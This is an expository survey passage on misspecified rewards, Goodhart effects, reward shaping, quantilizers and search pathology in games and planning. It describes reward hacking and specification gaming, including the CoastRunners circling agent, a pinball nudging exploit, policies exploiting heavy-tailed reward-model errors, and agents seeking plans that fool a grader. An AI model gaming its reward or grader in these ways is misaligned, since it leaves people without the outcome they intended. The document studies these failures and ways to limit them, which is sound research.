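AlphaZero's value network predicts the result of a game, which the rules of chess determine. If the network overrates a type of position, the program plays toward it and loses more often than predicted, and training then lowers the scores. A deeper search can also correct the estimate for a single decision. These corrections can be slow or incomplete, but a wrong score is still an error by the program's own standard, which is the result of the game.

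A misspecified reward has no such check. True value in reinforcement learning is a sum of expected rewards, so if the designer specifies the wrong reward, the agent learns to estimate the wrong quantity. For example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners got a high score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Its value estimates may have been accurate, because circling did earn more points.

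With a reward like this, planning further ahead can make the behaviour worse. Suppose finishing a race earns 5 points and ends the run, while circling earns 1 point per step. An agent that plans three steps ahead and ignores later rewards finishes the race, because 5 is more than 3. An agent that plans ten steps ahead circles, because 10 is more than 5. The second agent estimates its return more accurately but is less useful to a designer who wanted it to race.

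The same function can serve as an estimate or as a goal. A reward model, for example, is a network trained on people's judgements to predict which outputs they will prefer. It serves as an estimate while people keep judging new outputs and correcting it. If developers freeze the model and train another system to maximise its score, the score is that system's only standard, so any error in the model becomes part of the system's goal.

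### Goals that leave something out

AI research often assumes that better optimisation gives people more of what they want. According to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), this assumption is sure to be justified only if the objective is complete. The paper studies what happens when the objective leaves out something people care about.

In their model, a state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ determines which states are possible, and $C$ also increases with each attribute. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J<L$, and increases with each of those. The robot then raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

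The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could increase its proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute.

The second theorem says when this must eventually make the person worse off than any level $u$ we care to name. It assumes that the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof has three steps:

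1. Among the possible states with utility of at least $u$, take the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. Lower an omitted attribute from there and use the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$.
3. As the robot pushes the proxy towards its limit, it must pass the score from step 1. Every state above that score has utility below $u$.

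The argument doesn't depend on how the robot optimises. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can maximise while repeatedly returning to that level of utility.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes' values can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1 for the two proxy attributes and 7 for the others, and shifts resources evenly.

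| Each proxy attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Increasing the proxy also increases true value until the system reaches the best possible state, where all four attributes are 5. Increasing it further eventually leaves the system in a worse state than it started in. The decline stops at 14.1 because lowering an attribute below zero would free no more resources under this constraint. Losses can be unlimited only if cutting an omitted attribute always frees more resources.

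The theorem covers only the eventual outcome, not how soon the decline begins. Designers who stopped this system halfway would get everything they wanted. Knowing when to stop is hard because the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this prevents harm but also prevents progress, because all the resources are already in use. The other is to regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. At the start, these are revenue and engagement quality, and once all four attributes reach 5, it is time to stop. This remedy works only if the robot moves slowly compared with the person's corrections and doesn't waste resources. Without these assumptions, the safest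 choice is to turn the robot off immediately.

Combining the remedies leads to the best state. Each proxy then includes the attributes that matter most and least, while the robot holds the others fixed. Here, the robot could first trade diversity against revenue, bringing both to 5, and then trade well-being against engagement quality. The person still has to know which attributes matter more at each stage, and community well-being was left out because it is hard to measure.

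### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy that omits nothing but contains an error. The reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Their setting is the training of language models against a learned reward model, where developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution $P$ and an original distribution $Q$ is

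$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a model close to the original doesn't limit how much it can exploit the reward's errors if the reward has a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In that case, some policies have both an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original model as close to zero as we like.

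To see why, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above it to $c/t$. Those rewards are all above $t$, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a tail that falls as $t^{-3}$ with an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$. In each row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

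| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the new policy behaves like the original 999 times in 1,000 and gets an enormous reward the remaining time. If the true utility has a light tail, the average true utility hardly changes, so the enormous rewards must come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the utility.

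The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all options with a reward above some threshold, this time assuming that error and utility are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the utility's, the average utility of the chosen options falls back to that of the original distribution as the threshold rises. Suppose the error again has a tail of $t^{-3}$ and the threshold is 100. An option with a utility of 2 needs an error above 98, which is only 6% more likely than an error above 100, so passing the threshold is almost no evidence of high utility. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, an option with a utility of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with a utility of 0. In that case, the average utility of the chosen options rises without limit as the threshold rises,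 provided that utility itself has no upper limit.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether Goodhart's law takes its weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, or its strong form, in which it does harm.

Even if the error is light-tailed, selecting for higher scores may not keep raising utility when the size of the error depends on the utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal. Options with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have an exact score. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a huge error than from an excellent option. However high the threshold, the average utility of the chosen options never gets much above 1. Kwa and colleagues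 give the limit as 0, but the calculation leads to 1, because options with a utility near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. Either limit supports their point that the average utility stops rising.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. The scores of text written by a language model looked roughly normal, and an automated search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for those models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Other researchers have measured overoptimisation in reward models, but Kwa and colleagues think this is probably due to errors that depend on utility.

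The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, and training may not find them. A bounded reward rules them out. AlphaZero's value network avoids this failure because its output lies between −1 and 1, but its errors can still depend on the position. Bounding a reward is a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

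### Adding an estimate to the reward

Designers sometimes add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping. Suppose an agent has to reach a door, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The designer adds 1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step away. The agent is one step from the door and, before each move, plans three steps ahead without discounting. Going straight through the door earns 1 + 10 = 11. Stepping back and then forward twice earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so the agent steps back. It then plans to walk through the door in two steps, but after the first step it is back where it started, so it steps back again and never goes through.

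Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of adding rewards that avoids this. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over $T$ steps, the additions telescope, because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

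$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If terminal states have a potential of zero, the total for a finished task is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. The same holds for a task that never ends if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the potential is minus the distance to the door and there is no discounting, a step towards the door adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1. The detour then totals −1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 11, the same as going straight through, and any discounting of the 10 makes the direct route better.

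Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some task. A designer who wants to use such a change must therefore know more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all transformations of a reward that preserve the best policies.

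A potential is closely related to an evaluation function. If a planner stops after $h$ steps and adds up the shaped rewards, its total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}+\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan, and the rest is the formula for lookahead with $\Phi$ as the evaluation function. A planner that uses shaped rewards and no evaluation function therefore chooses the same plan as one that uses ordinary rewards and scores the last state with $\Phi$. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for learning. An agent that learns from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from ordinary rewards and takes its initial value estimates from the potential.

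How a designer adds a guess therefore determines whether it acts as an estimate or as part of the goal. If a chess program gets a permanent bonus for every captured piece, it may delay checkmate to capture more. If material is a potential instead, the program gains points for each capture but loses them all when the game ends. The guess still influences the search and early learning, but the results can correct it.

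### Rewards for a planner that can't see far

The shaping guarantee applies to the best policy, which a limited planner may not find. In the door example, an agent six steps away that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to approach the door without a bonus, because all its plans score zero. With the faulty bonus for steps forward, it walks straight there, because two steps forward score 2 and a detour scores 1. Once it is next to the door, going through scores 11. So the bonus that traps a three-step planner forever gets a two-step planner through the door.

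Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that a designer can do better by giving a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's own. An ordinary reward both guides the agent and measures its success. They separate these roles and look for the guiding reward that leads to the best behaviour under the designer's objective, a search known as the optimal reward problem. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, they propose using the agent's experience to adjust the guiding reward during its lifetime.

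In the door example, a potential based on distance would have helped the two-step planner without trapping the three-step planner, but a designer can't write that potential without knowing where the door is. If nobody knows, a small reward for visiting places the agent hasn't been to recently might help it find the door. That reward depends on the agent's history as well as its current position, so it isn't a potential over positions. An agent that could plan far ahead might keep exploring instead of leaving, so anyone who upgrades a planner would have to check whether its old reward still works.

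### Quantilizers

A designer can limit how strongly an agent selects by a faulty goal instead of correcting the goal. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. A $q$-quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% when $q=0.1$), in proportion to their original probability. At $q=1$ it reproduces the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution includes.

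A $q$-quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Suppose the score can overstate an action's true value but never understate it. If the overstatement averages $k$ under the base distribution, it averages at most $k/q$ under the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the limit as 10 times the original average for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

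For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all are correct except the highest, which omits a harm that makes that plan's true value 1,000 points lower than its score.

| Agent | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator ($q=1$) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 75 | 2 | 73 |
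| 0.1-quantilizer | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best setting here is about $q=0.14$, but a designer who could calculate that would already know about the bad plan. If the plan's hidden harm were 50,000, imitation would be best. The designer therefore needs at least a rough idea of how harmful the base distribution's hidden mistakes are.

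A quantilizer also fixes the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed table, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred requires a divergence of only 0.15. That is a 10-million-fold increase, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer can multiply the probability by at most 10.

This protection makes the agent weaker when the score is right. If a chess position has 30 equally likely moves and only one wins, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top three and usually misses the win, even with perfect scores. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply, so a separate 0.9-quantilizer on each of 40 moves can make a whole sequence up to $(1/0.9)^{40}\approx 68$ times as likely as it was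 under the base distribution. Ranking complete plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over those plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where the score can also understate the true value. If it understates by at most $c$, quantilizers still give the best guarantee, though a weaker one. If it can understate by any amount but overstate by at most $c$, either imitation or maximising gives the best guarantee. If both errors are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. In his post *when to use quantilization*, Carey adds that adding a bonus for human-like actions to the score doesn't give the same protection, because the agent may still settle on one action that does enormous hidden harm.

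Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a pinball game, players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which the designer supposedly didn't want. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the misleading reward did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded attempts per task and only approximated the distribution that the theory assumes.

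### Turner's argument against grading plans

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to a common picture of advanced agents in which a grader scores possible plans and the agent looks for the plan with the highest grade. Suppose developers want diamonds and train a grader to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce. Turner argues that the resulting agent's goal is a high prediction, which is a different thing from diamonds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

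1. The grader is accurate on plans like those its developers had in mind.
2. Among all possible plans, some would get a very high grade without producing many diamonds, because they exploit the grader's mistakes.
3. An agent that cares only about the grade has no reason to avoid these plans, and if they have the highest grades, it has a reason to look for them.
4. A more capable agent is better at finding them, so the developers need an ever more accurate grader to keep up.

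An agent that cared about diamonds would also sometimes misjudge its plans. But it would have no reason to look for plans that fooled its judgement, since those wouldn't produce diamonds. Turner concludes that developers shouldn't direct a superintelligent system to maximise their ratings of its plans.

One reply is that grading plans is sometimes unavoidable. A system that can neither copy existing behaviour nor learn from huge numbers of practice games has to plan with a model of the world and score the results. Defenders of this view point out that Go programs optimise directly and pursue the right goal. But a Go program's scores are estimates that final results keep correcting. A grader of plans for the real world may never get such corrections, or may get them only after the agent has carried out a bad plan.

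A stronger reply is that scoring plans doesn't make an agent care about scores. Someone who wants a million dollars could plan a way to convince themselves that they had made the money, but they don't want to, so they don't look for one. On this view, Turner's argument applies to an unusual agent whose goal is the score itself, while most planners use their evaluations only as a means to something else.

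This reply counters the idea that an ordinary planner would set out to deceive its own grader, but it doesn't remove the problem of selection. Berliner's chess programs weren't trying to fool their evaluation functions and had no model of how those functions worked, yet they chose moves that pushed a loss beyond the depth limit because those moves scored best. A planner that compares enough plans can find its grader's mistakes in the same way. How much this matters depends on how many misleading plans it considers and how high they score. An agent that deliberately looked for such plans would find more of them.

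Critics also point out that any agent needs correct evaluations of its plans, however its developers build it. Turner's diamond-seeking agent could still choose a bad plan by mistake. His proposal reduces the pressure on the evaluations, since the agent isn't trying to exploit them, but developers still need a way to give the agent the goal of making diamonds. If they reward it for what looks to them like diamond production, the reward can be wrong too.

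Another option is to keep the grader and restrain the agent, for example with a quantilizer. Turner's side replies that the restraint must then hold whenever the agent runs, and that the agent has no reason of its own to preserve it. They add that if developers understood an agent's internal workings well enough to restrain it reliably, they could shape its goals directly. This argument may overstate how much developers need to understand, because they can limit how far an agent departs from a known distribution of actions without knowing its goals.

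## Experiments in games and planning: whether deeper search decides better

Matches between a chess program and a copy of itself that searches one ply less directly measure how much the extra ply improves play. In 1982, Ken Thompson ran such matches between copies of Belle that shared an evaluation function and differed only in search depth. At the depths he tried, all below ten plies, each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

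The gain from an extra ply shrinks as programs look further ahead. Andreas Junghanns, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues reported signs of this in chess in 1997. A few years later, Ernst Heinz confirmed it with more than 17,000 games between copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the deeper copy won a smaller share of its games and drew more, while its share of losses hardly changed. An extra ply still helped at the deepest setting.

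Depth is a poor unit for comparing current engines. Stockfish cuts short the lines that look unpromising and extends others, so a nominal depth of 20 means 20 plies in some lines and far fewer in most. Testers usually compare thinking time or the number of positions searched instead.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that programs for all the popular games have almost always played better when they searched deeper. But a match between copies of one program searching to different depths can hide mistakes that both copies make. If both score a fortress as a win, neither exploits the other's error. Each game also gives only one result for dozens of decisions, so a match can't show which decisions the extra search improved.

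Better play from deeper search does not prove that the evaluation function is good. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a 1994 experiment by Don Beal and Martin Smith in which a program gave random scores to the positions at its depth limit and still played better chess when it searched deeper. The selection effect may explain this, because the highest of many random scores is usually higher than the highest of a few. Positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few therefore tend to get high backed-up scores, and having more moves than the opponent is usually an advantage in chess.

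### Endgames with known values

Researchers need the true values of positions to check individual decisions. In chess, endgame tablebases provide these values by listing the result of each position under best play. They now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces. They kept every position where the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million, and had Leela choose one move in each. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela was not penalized for winning slowly.

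The experiments compared a strong network with one saved after only 60 training updates. Each network played first without search, choosing the move it gave the highest probability, and then with up to 1,600 simulations (simulated lines of play) per move. The table totals the counts for the six four-piece endings in Haque's (2021) master's thesis, which covers the same experiments in more detail.

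| Simulations per move | Mistakes, early network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

More search helped both networks at every step, but it helped the strong one much more. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made about 530 times fewer mistakes than without search, and the early network about 26 times fewer. The early network with 1,600 simulations still made more mistakes than the strong network with none. The early network was also somewhat smaller, so training may not account for the whole difference.

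Haque repeated the test on about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network chose wrongly in 1.86% of them without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. Both rates are far higher than the 0.23% and 0.0004% in the four-piece endings. The trend suggests that endings with very few pieces understate how often Leela errs in fuller positions, but these results can't establish its error rate with 20 or 30 pieces on the board.

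The thesis also shows which mistakes search corrects. Haque sorted winning positions by the number of plies to the win, and drawn positions by the number of plies in the longest loss after a wrong move. Without search, the network did worst at the lengths with the fewest positions, even when those lengths were short and the positions simple. In queen against rook, 400 simulations corrected every mistake at the shorter lengths but left some at the longer ones. Search is therefore most reliable when the decisive event is close enough to find, regardless of the network's evaluation.

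Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on both engines. Without search, Stockfish chose wrongly in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. With a search of 400 positions, which they tested in four endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better in normal use.

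These studies counted wrong moves rather than wrong scores, and deeper search can reduce one while increasing the other. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko on the chess endgame of king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the scores less accurate but improve the choice of move. The scores at the depth limit were biased by similar amounts, so the bias hardly affected their order. If the program showed its score to a user, the deeper search would give them a more misleading score even though the program played better.

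### Correct moves that search spoils

In some positions, Leela's network ranks the right move first, but the search selects a worse one. Haque gives an example with a king and one pawn on each side. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network gives the pawn push a slightly higher probability, 0.356 against 0.348. But it scores the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105, and with 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations Leela plays the king move.

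In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then gives three checks. The third, on the fifteenth ply, attacks Black's king with Black's queen behind it, so the king has to move and White takes the queen. The search reaches these positions after about 2,200 simulations and scores them above 0.99. From about 2,700 simulations on, Leela pushes the pawn.

A second position, with queen and rook against queen, is stranger:

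| Simulations | Leela's choice |
|---|---|
| up to 36 | a winning move |
| 37 to 80,187 | a move that only draws |
| more than 80,187 | a different winning move |

Leela's training uses 800 simulations per move, so the mistake persists up to about 100 times that number. Someone who tested 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would get the same result each time and might take this as a sign that the move was right.

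Haque traces both cases to the way Leela's search works. At first, the network's move probabilities strongly influence which moves the search explores. As the number of simulations grows, the average scores become the main influence. If the scores of positions close to the current one are wrong, they can override a correct first choice until the search reaches positions that the network scores more accurately.

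Cases where deeper search replaces a right choice with a wrong one are compatible with the falling totals in the table. Suppose a program chooses wrongly in 100 of 1,000 positions, and a deeper search corrects 60 of those choices but spoils 10 that were right. The number of mistakes falls by half, to 50, even though the program now does worse in 1% of positions. Match results and error rates measure only this net effect. That is enough for ordinary play, but not for play against an opponent who can steer the game towards the 1%, as programs trained to exploit Go engines do.

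### How common the local losses are

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found positions of this kind in two chess endgames, in the African board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Zuckerman and colleagues report that between 5.5% and 9.2% of the chess positions were pathological, as were 19.7% of the 8-puzzle positions. Deeper search still helped in the chess endgames as a whole.

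In kalah, players take turns emptying one of their pits and dropping the seeds one by one into the pits that follow, and whoever collects more seeds wins. With enough pits to choose from, deeper search made decisions worse throughout the game. Zuckerman and colleagues call this the first real game to show consistent pathology, but Nau and colleagues had changed the rules to make it easier to study. The game ended after a fixed number of moves, players could pass by choosing an empty pit, and they didn't get the usual extra turn for ending a move in their own store. Pearl thought early endings made deeper search work in real games, and the fixed length removes them. The result is good evidence that a game with sensible rules can be pathological, but weaker evidence about kalah as people play it.

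Zuckerman and colleagues used the same modified game to test error-minimising minimax, which tracks how likely each score is to be wrong. Across 10,000 random starting boards at each depth, it won more often than ordinary minimax. But both methods searched to the same depth, so the results don't reflect the extra computation needed to search without alpha-beta pruning.

The 8-puzzle has only one player, so minimax cannot be the cause there. In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Luštrek explains how deeper search can lead to worse decisions without an opponent, using a small tree that Vadim Bulitko and colleagues had built to demonstrate this. An agent chooses between two moves to minimize total cost. It picks the worse move 46.1% of the time when it searches one ply and 48.6% of the time when it searches two.

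The better move leads to one continuation with a low cost and another with a much higher cost. The worse move leads to two continuations with nearly equal costs. When the agent takes the lower of two noisy estimates, the result comes out lower if the true costs are close, because either estimate could be the lower one. Searching to the second ply therefore makes the worse move look better than it is. When Luštrek raised the cost of the higher-cost continuation further, the error after two plies rose to 50.7%, although he had only changed an option that a sensible agent would never take.

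In larger sets of random trees, he found that the problem was less common when estimated total costs never fell along a path. This finding is useful for designing evaluation functions, but it didn't carry over to a more realistic task.

### Finding a path on a map

Characters in computer games often have to start walking before a program can work out their whole route. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, studied an algorithm for this on five maps from a commercial role-playing game. With a lookahead of $d$ moves, it works as follows:

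1. The program examines every square the character can reach within $d$ moves.
2. For each square at the edge of this area, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining distance. The estimate assumes that there are no obstacles.
3. If the lowest total is higher than the stored estimate for the character's present square, the program raises that estimate.
4. The character walks all the way to the square with the lowest total, and the program searches again from there.

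The third step is a form of learning. Without it, a character could walk back and forth in a dead end forever, because the square nearest the goal would always look best.

They generated 1,000 problems with shortest paths of 90 to 100 and solved each with lookaheads from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one increase in lookahead made the path longer. This percentage makes the harm look more frequent than it was, because each problem allowed nine comparisons between neighbouring depths and one longer path was enough to count. On average, the path got longer in between two and three of the nine comparisons. If depth had no effect and the ten path lengths came in random order, the average would be 4.5.

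The percentage is still much higher than the maps alone can explain. Luštrek and Bulitko also put the character on individual squares and had it make a single decision, without any learning. Only 3.9% of squares had a lookahead depth that led to the correct choice when the next deeper one did not. They then changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The table shows how many problems had at least one increase in the share of wrong moves.

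| Experiment | Problems affected |
|---|---|
| Normal algorithm | 93.7% |
| Same walk, but moves judged without the learned estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| Same squares for every lookahead, taken from the normal walks, no learning | 23.2% |
| Same squares for every lookahead, chosen at random, no learning | 16.9% |

Most of the trouble therefore comes from how the algorithm uses its search. A character with a short lookahead revisits the same squares more often, so it benefits more from learned estimates and performs about as well as characters that search deeper. When depths perform similarly, a small effect can make the deeper search do worse.

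The larger effect comes from the fourth step. On open ground, a search with a lookahead of 10 examines $21^2=441$ squares, but the character then takes 10 moves without searching again, so the search averages only about 44 squares per move. A lookahead of 1 examines 9 squares per move. The deeper search therefore has a much smaller advantage than its depth suggests, and the character also commits to moves it might have changed after another search. Searching after every move gave paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter for lookaheads above 1, although it required examining up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

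In the corridor example from the section on error bounds, replanning after every step instead trapped the agent, because its scores never changed and it made the same mistake each time. The pathfinding program corrects its estimates as it goes, so a new search can lead to a different decision.

One cause is the score itself. An estimate that ignores obstacles is never too high, so the lowest total on the edge of the search often belongs to a square with a large obstacle between it and the goal. A deeper search compares more squares and is more likely to find one whose estimate is far too low. Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by reversing the errors, so that every estimate was too high by as much as it had been too low. The share of problems with longer paths at some greater depth fell only from 92.8% to 86.2%, and the share with at least four such increases rose from 18% to 55%. But paths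 became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and were nearly optimal. Designers can't copy this method, because reversing the errors requires the true distances. Still, the better estimate produced more of the severe cases, so counting pathological problems is a poor guide to performance.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Leela, like AlphaZero, uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The most common form, UCT, starts each simulation at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

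$$\bar Q_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}}.$$

Here $\bar Q_a$ is the average score so far for move $a$ from the point of view of the player to move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the number of visits to the position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours moves it has tried less often. As in AlphaZero, each simulation normally ends at a position that is new to the tree. UCT can score that position with an evaluation function or by playing the game out with random moves.

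Suppose one move averages 0.6 after 60 tries and another averages 0.5 after 10. With $c=1$, their totals are 0.87 and 1.15, so the search tries the second move next. With $c=0.2$, the totals are 0.65 and 0.63, so it tries the first. Leela and AlphaZero use a related rule in which the network's move probabilities also affect the second term.

Given unlimited time, UCT finds the best move, but it can take extremely long, partly because it averages the results of its searches. Suppose a move looks good except that one of the opponent's 30 replies wins by force. If the search tries each reply once and correctly scores the results as +1 or −1, the average is $(29-1)/30=0.93$, so the losing move looks excellent. Minimax would immediately score the move −1, but UCT has to return to the winning reply many times before the average falls.

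In 2010, Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied positions of this kind, in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. They called these positions shallow traps and argued that UCT tends to misjudge them. Shallow traps are common in chess, which may help explain why alpha-beta dominated chess for so long while Monte Carlo tree search first succeeded in Go. Search is pathological only when less of it leads to a better choice. A trap alone doesn't establish this, because UCT may misjudge it at every search budget.

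In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Khoi Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for cases where deeper search leads to worse decisions. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. Every move therefore keeps the win when the rate is 0, and only one does when it is 1. Because the construction fixes each position's true value in advance, they could study very large games without solving them.

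UCT searched 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, more search eventually led to worse choices at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large $c$. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Deeper search also led to worse choices for minimax with alpha-beta in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

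UCT can fail here even if every score is exactly right. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The program is winning, so one of its moves wins and the other loses. Their formulas give the share of positions won for the program at each level below the two moves:

| Plies below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
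| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The gap halves with every ply. If the search explores all lines about equally, most of the positions are at the deepest levels, where the two sides look almost the same, so a difference that was obvious at the first ply is hard to see in the average. The gap shrinks even faster with more moves per position. For ten moves and a critical rate of 0.9, each ply leaves only 19% of it.

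Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. For 1,000 simulations, that is about 8,500, which is so large that the scores don't affect which positions the search explores. Nobody would use a value that large. The experiments matter more than the theorem because the failure also occurred in them at much smaller values of $c$.

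To see whether chess resembles their games, they sampled positions and used 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of true values. In about 40 to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed which side was ahead. But their measure doesn't treat draws as a separate outcome. In a level position, a move that shifts the score from slightly above zero to slightly below counts as much as one that gives up a forced win, so the measure probably overstates how often a wrong move in chess changes the result.

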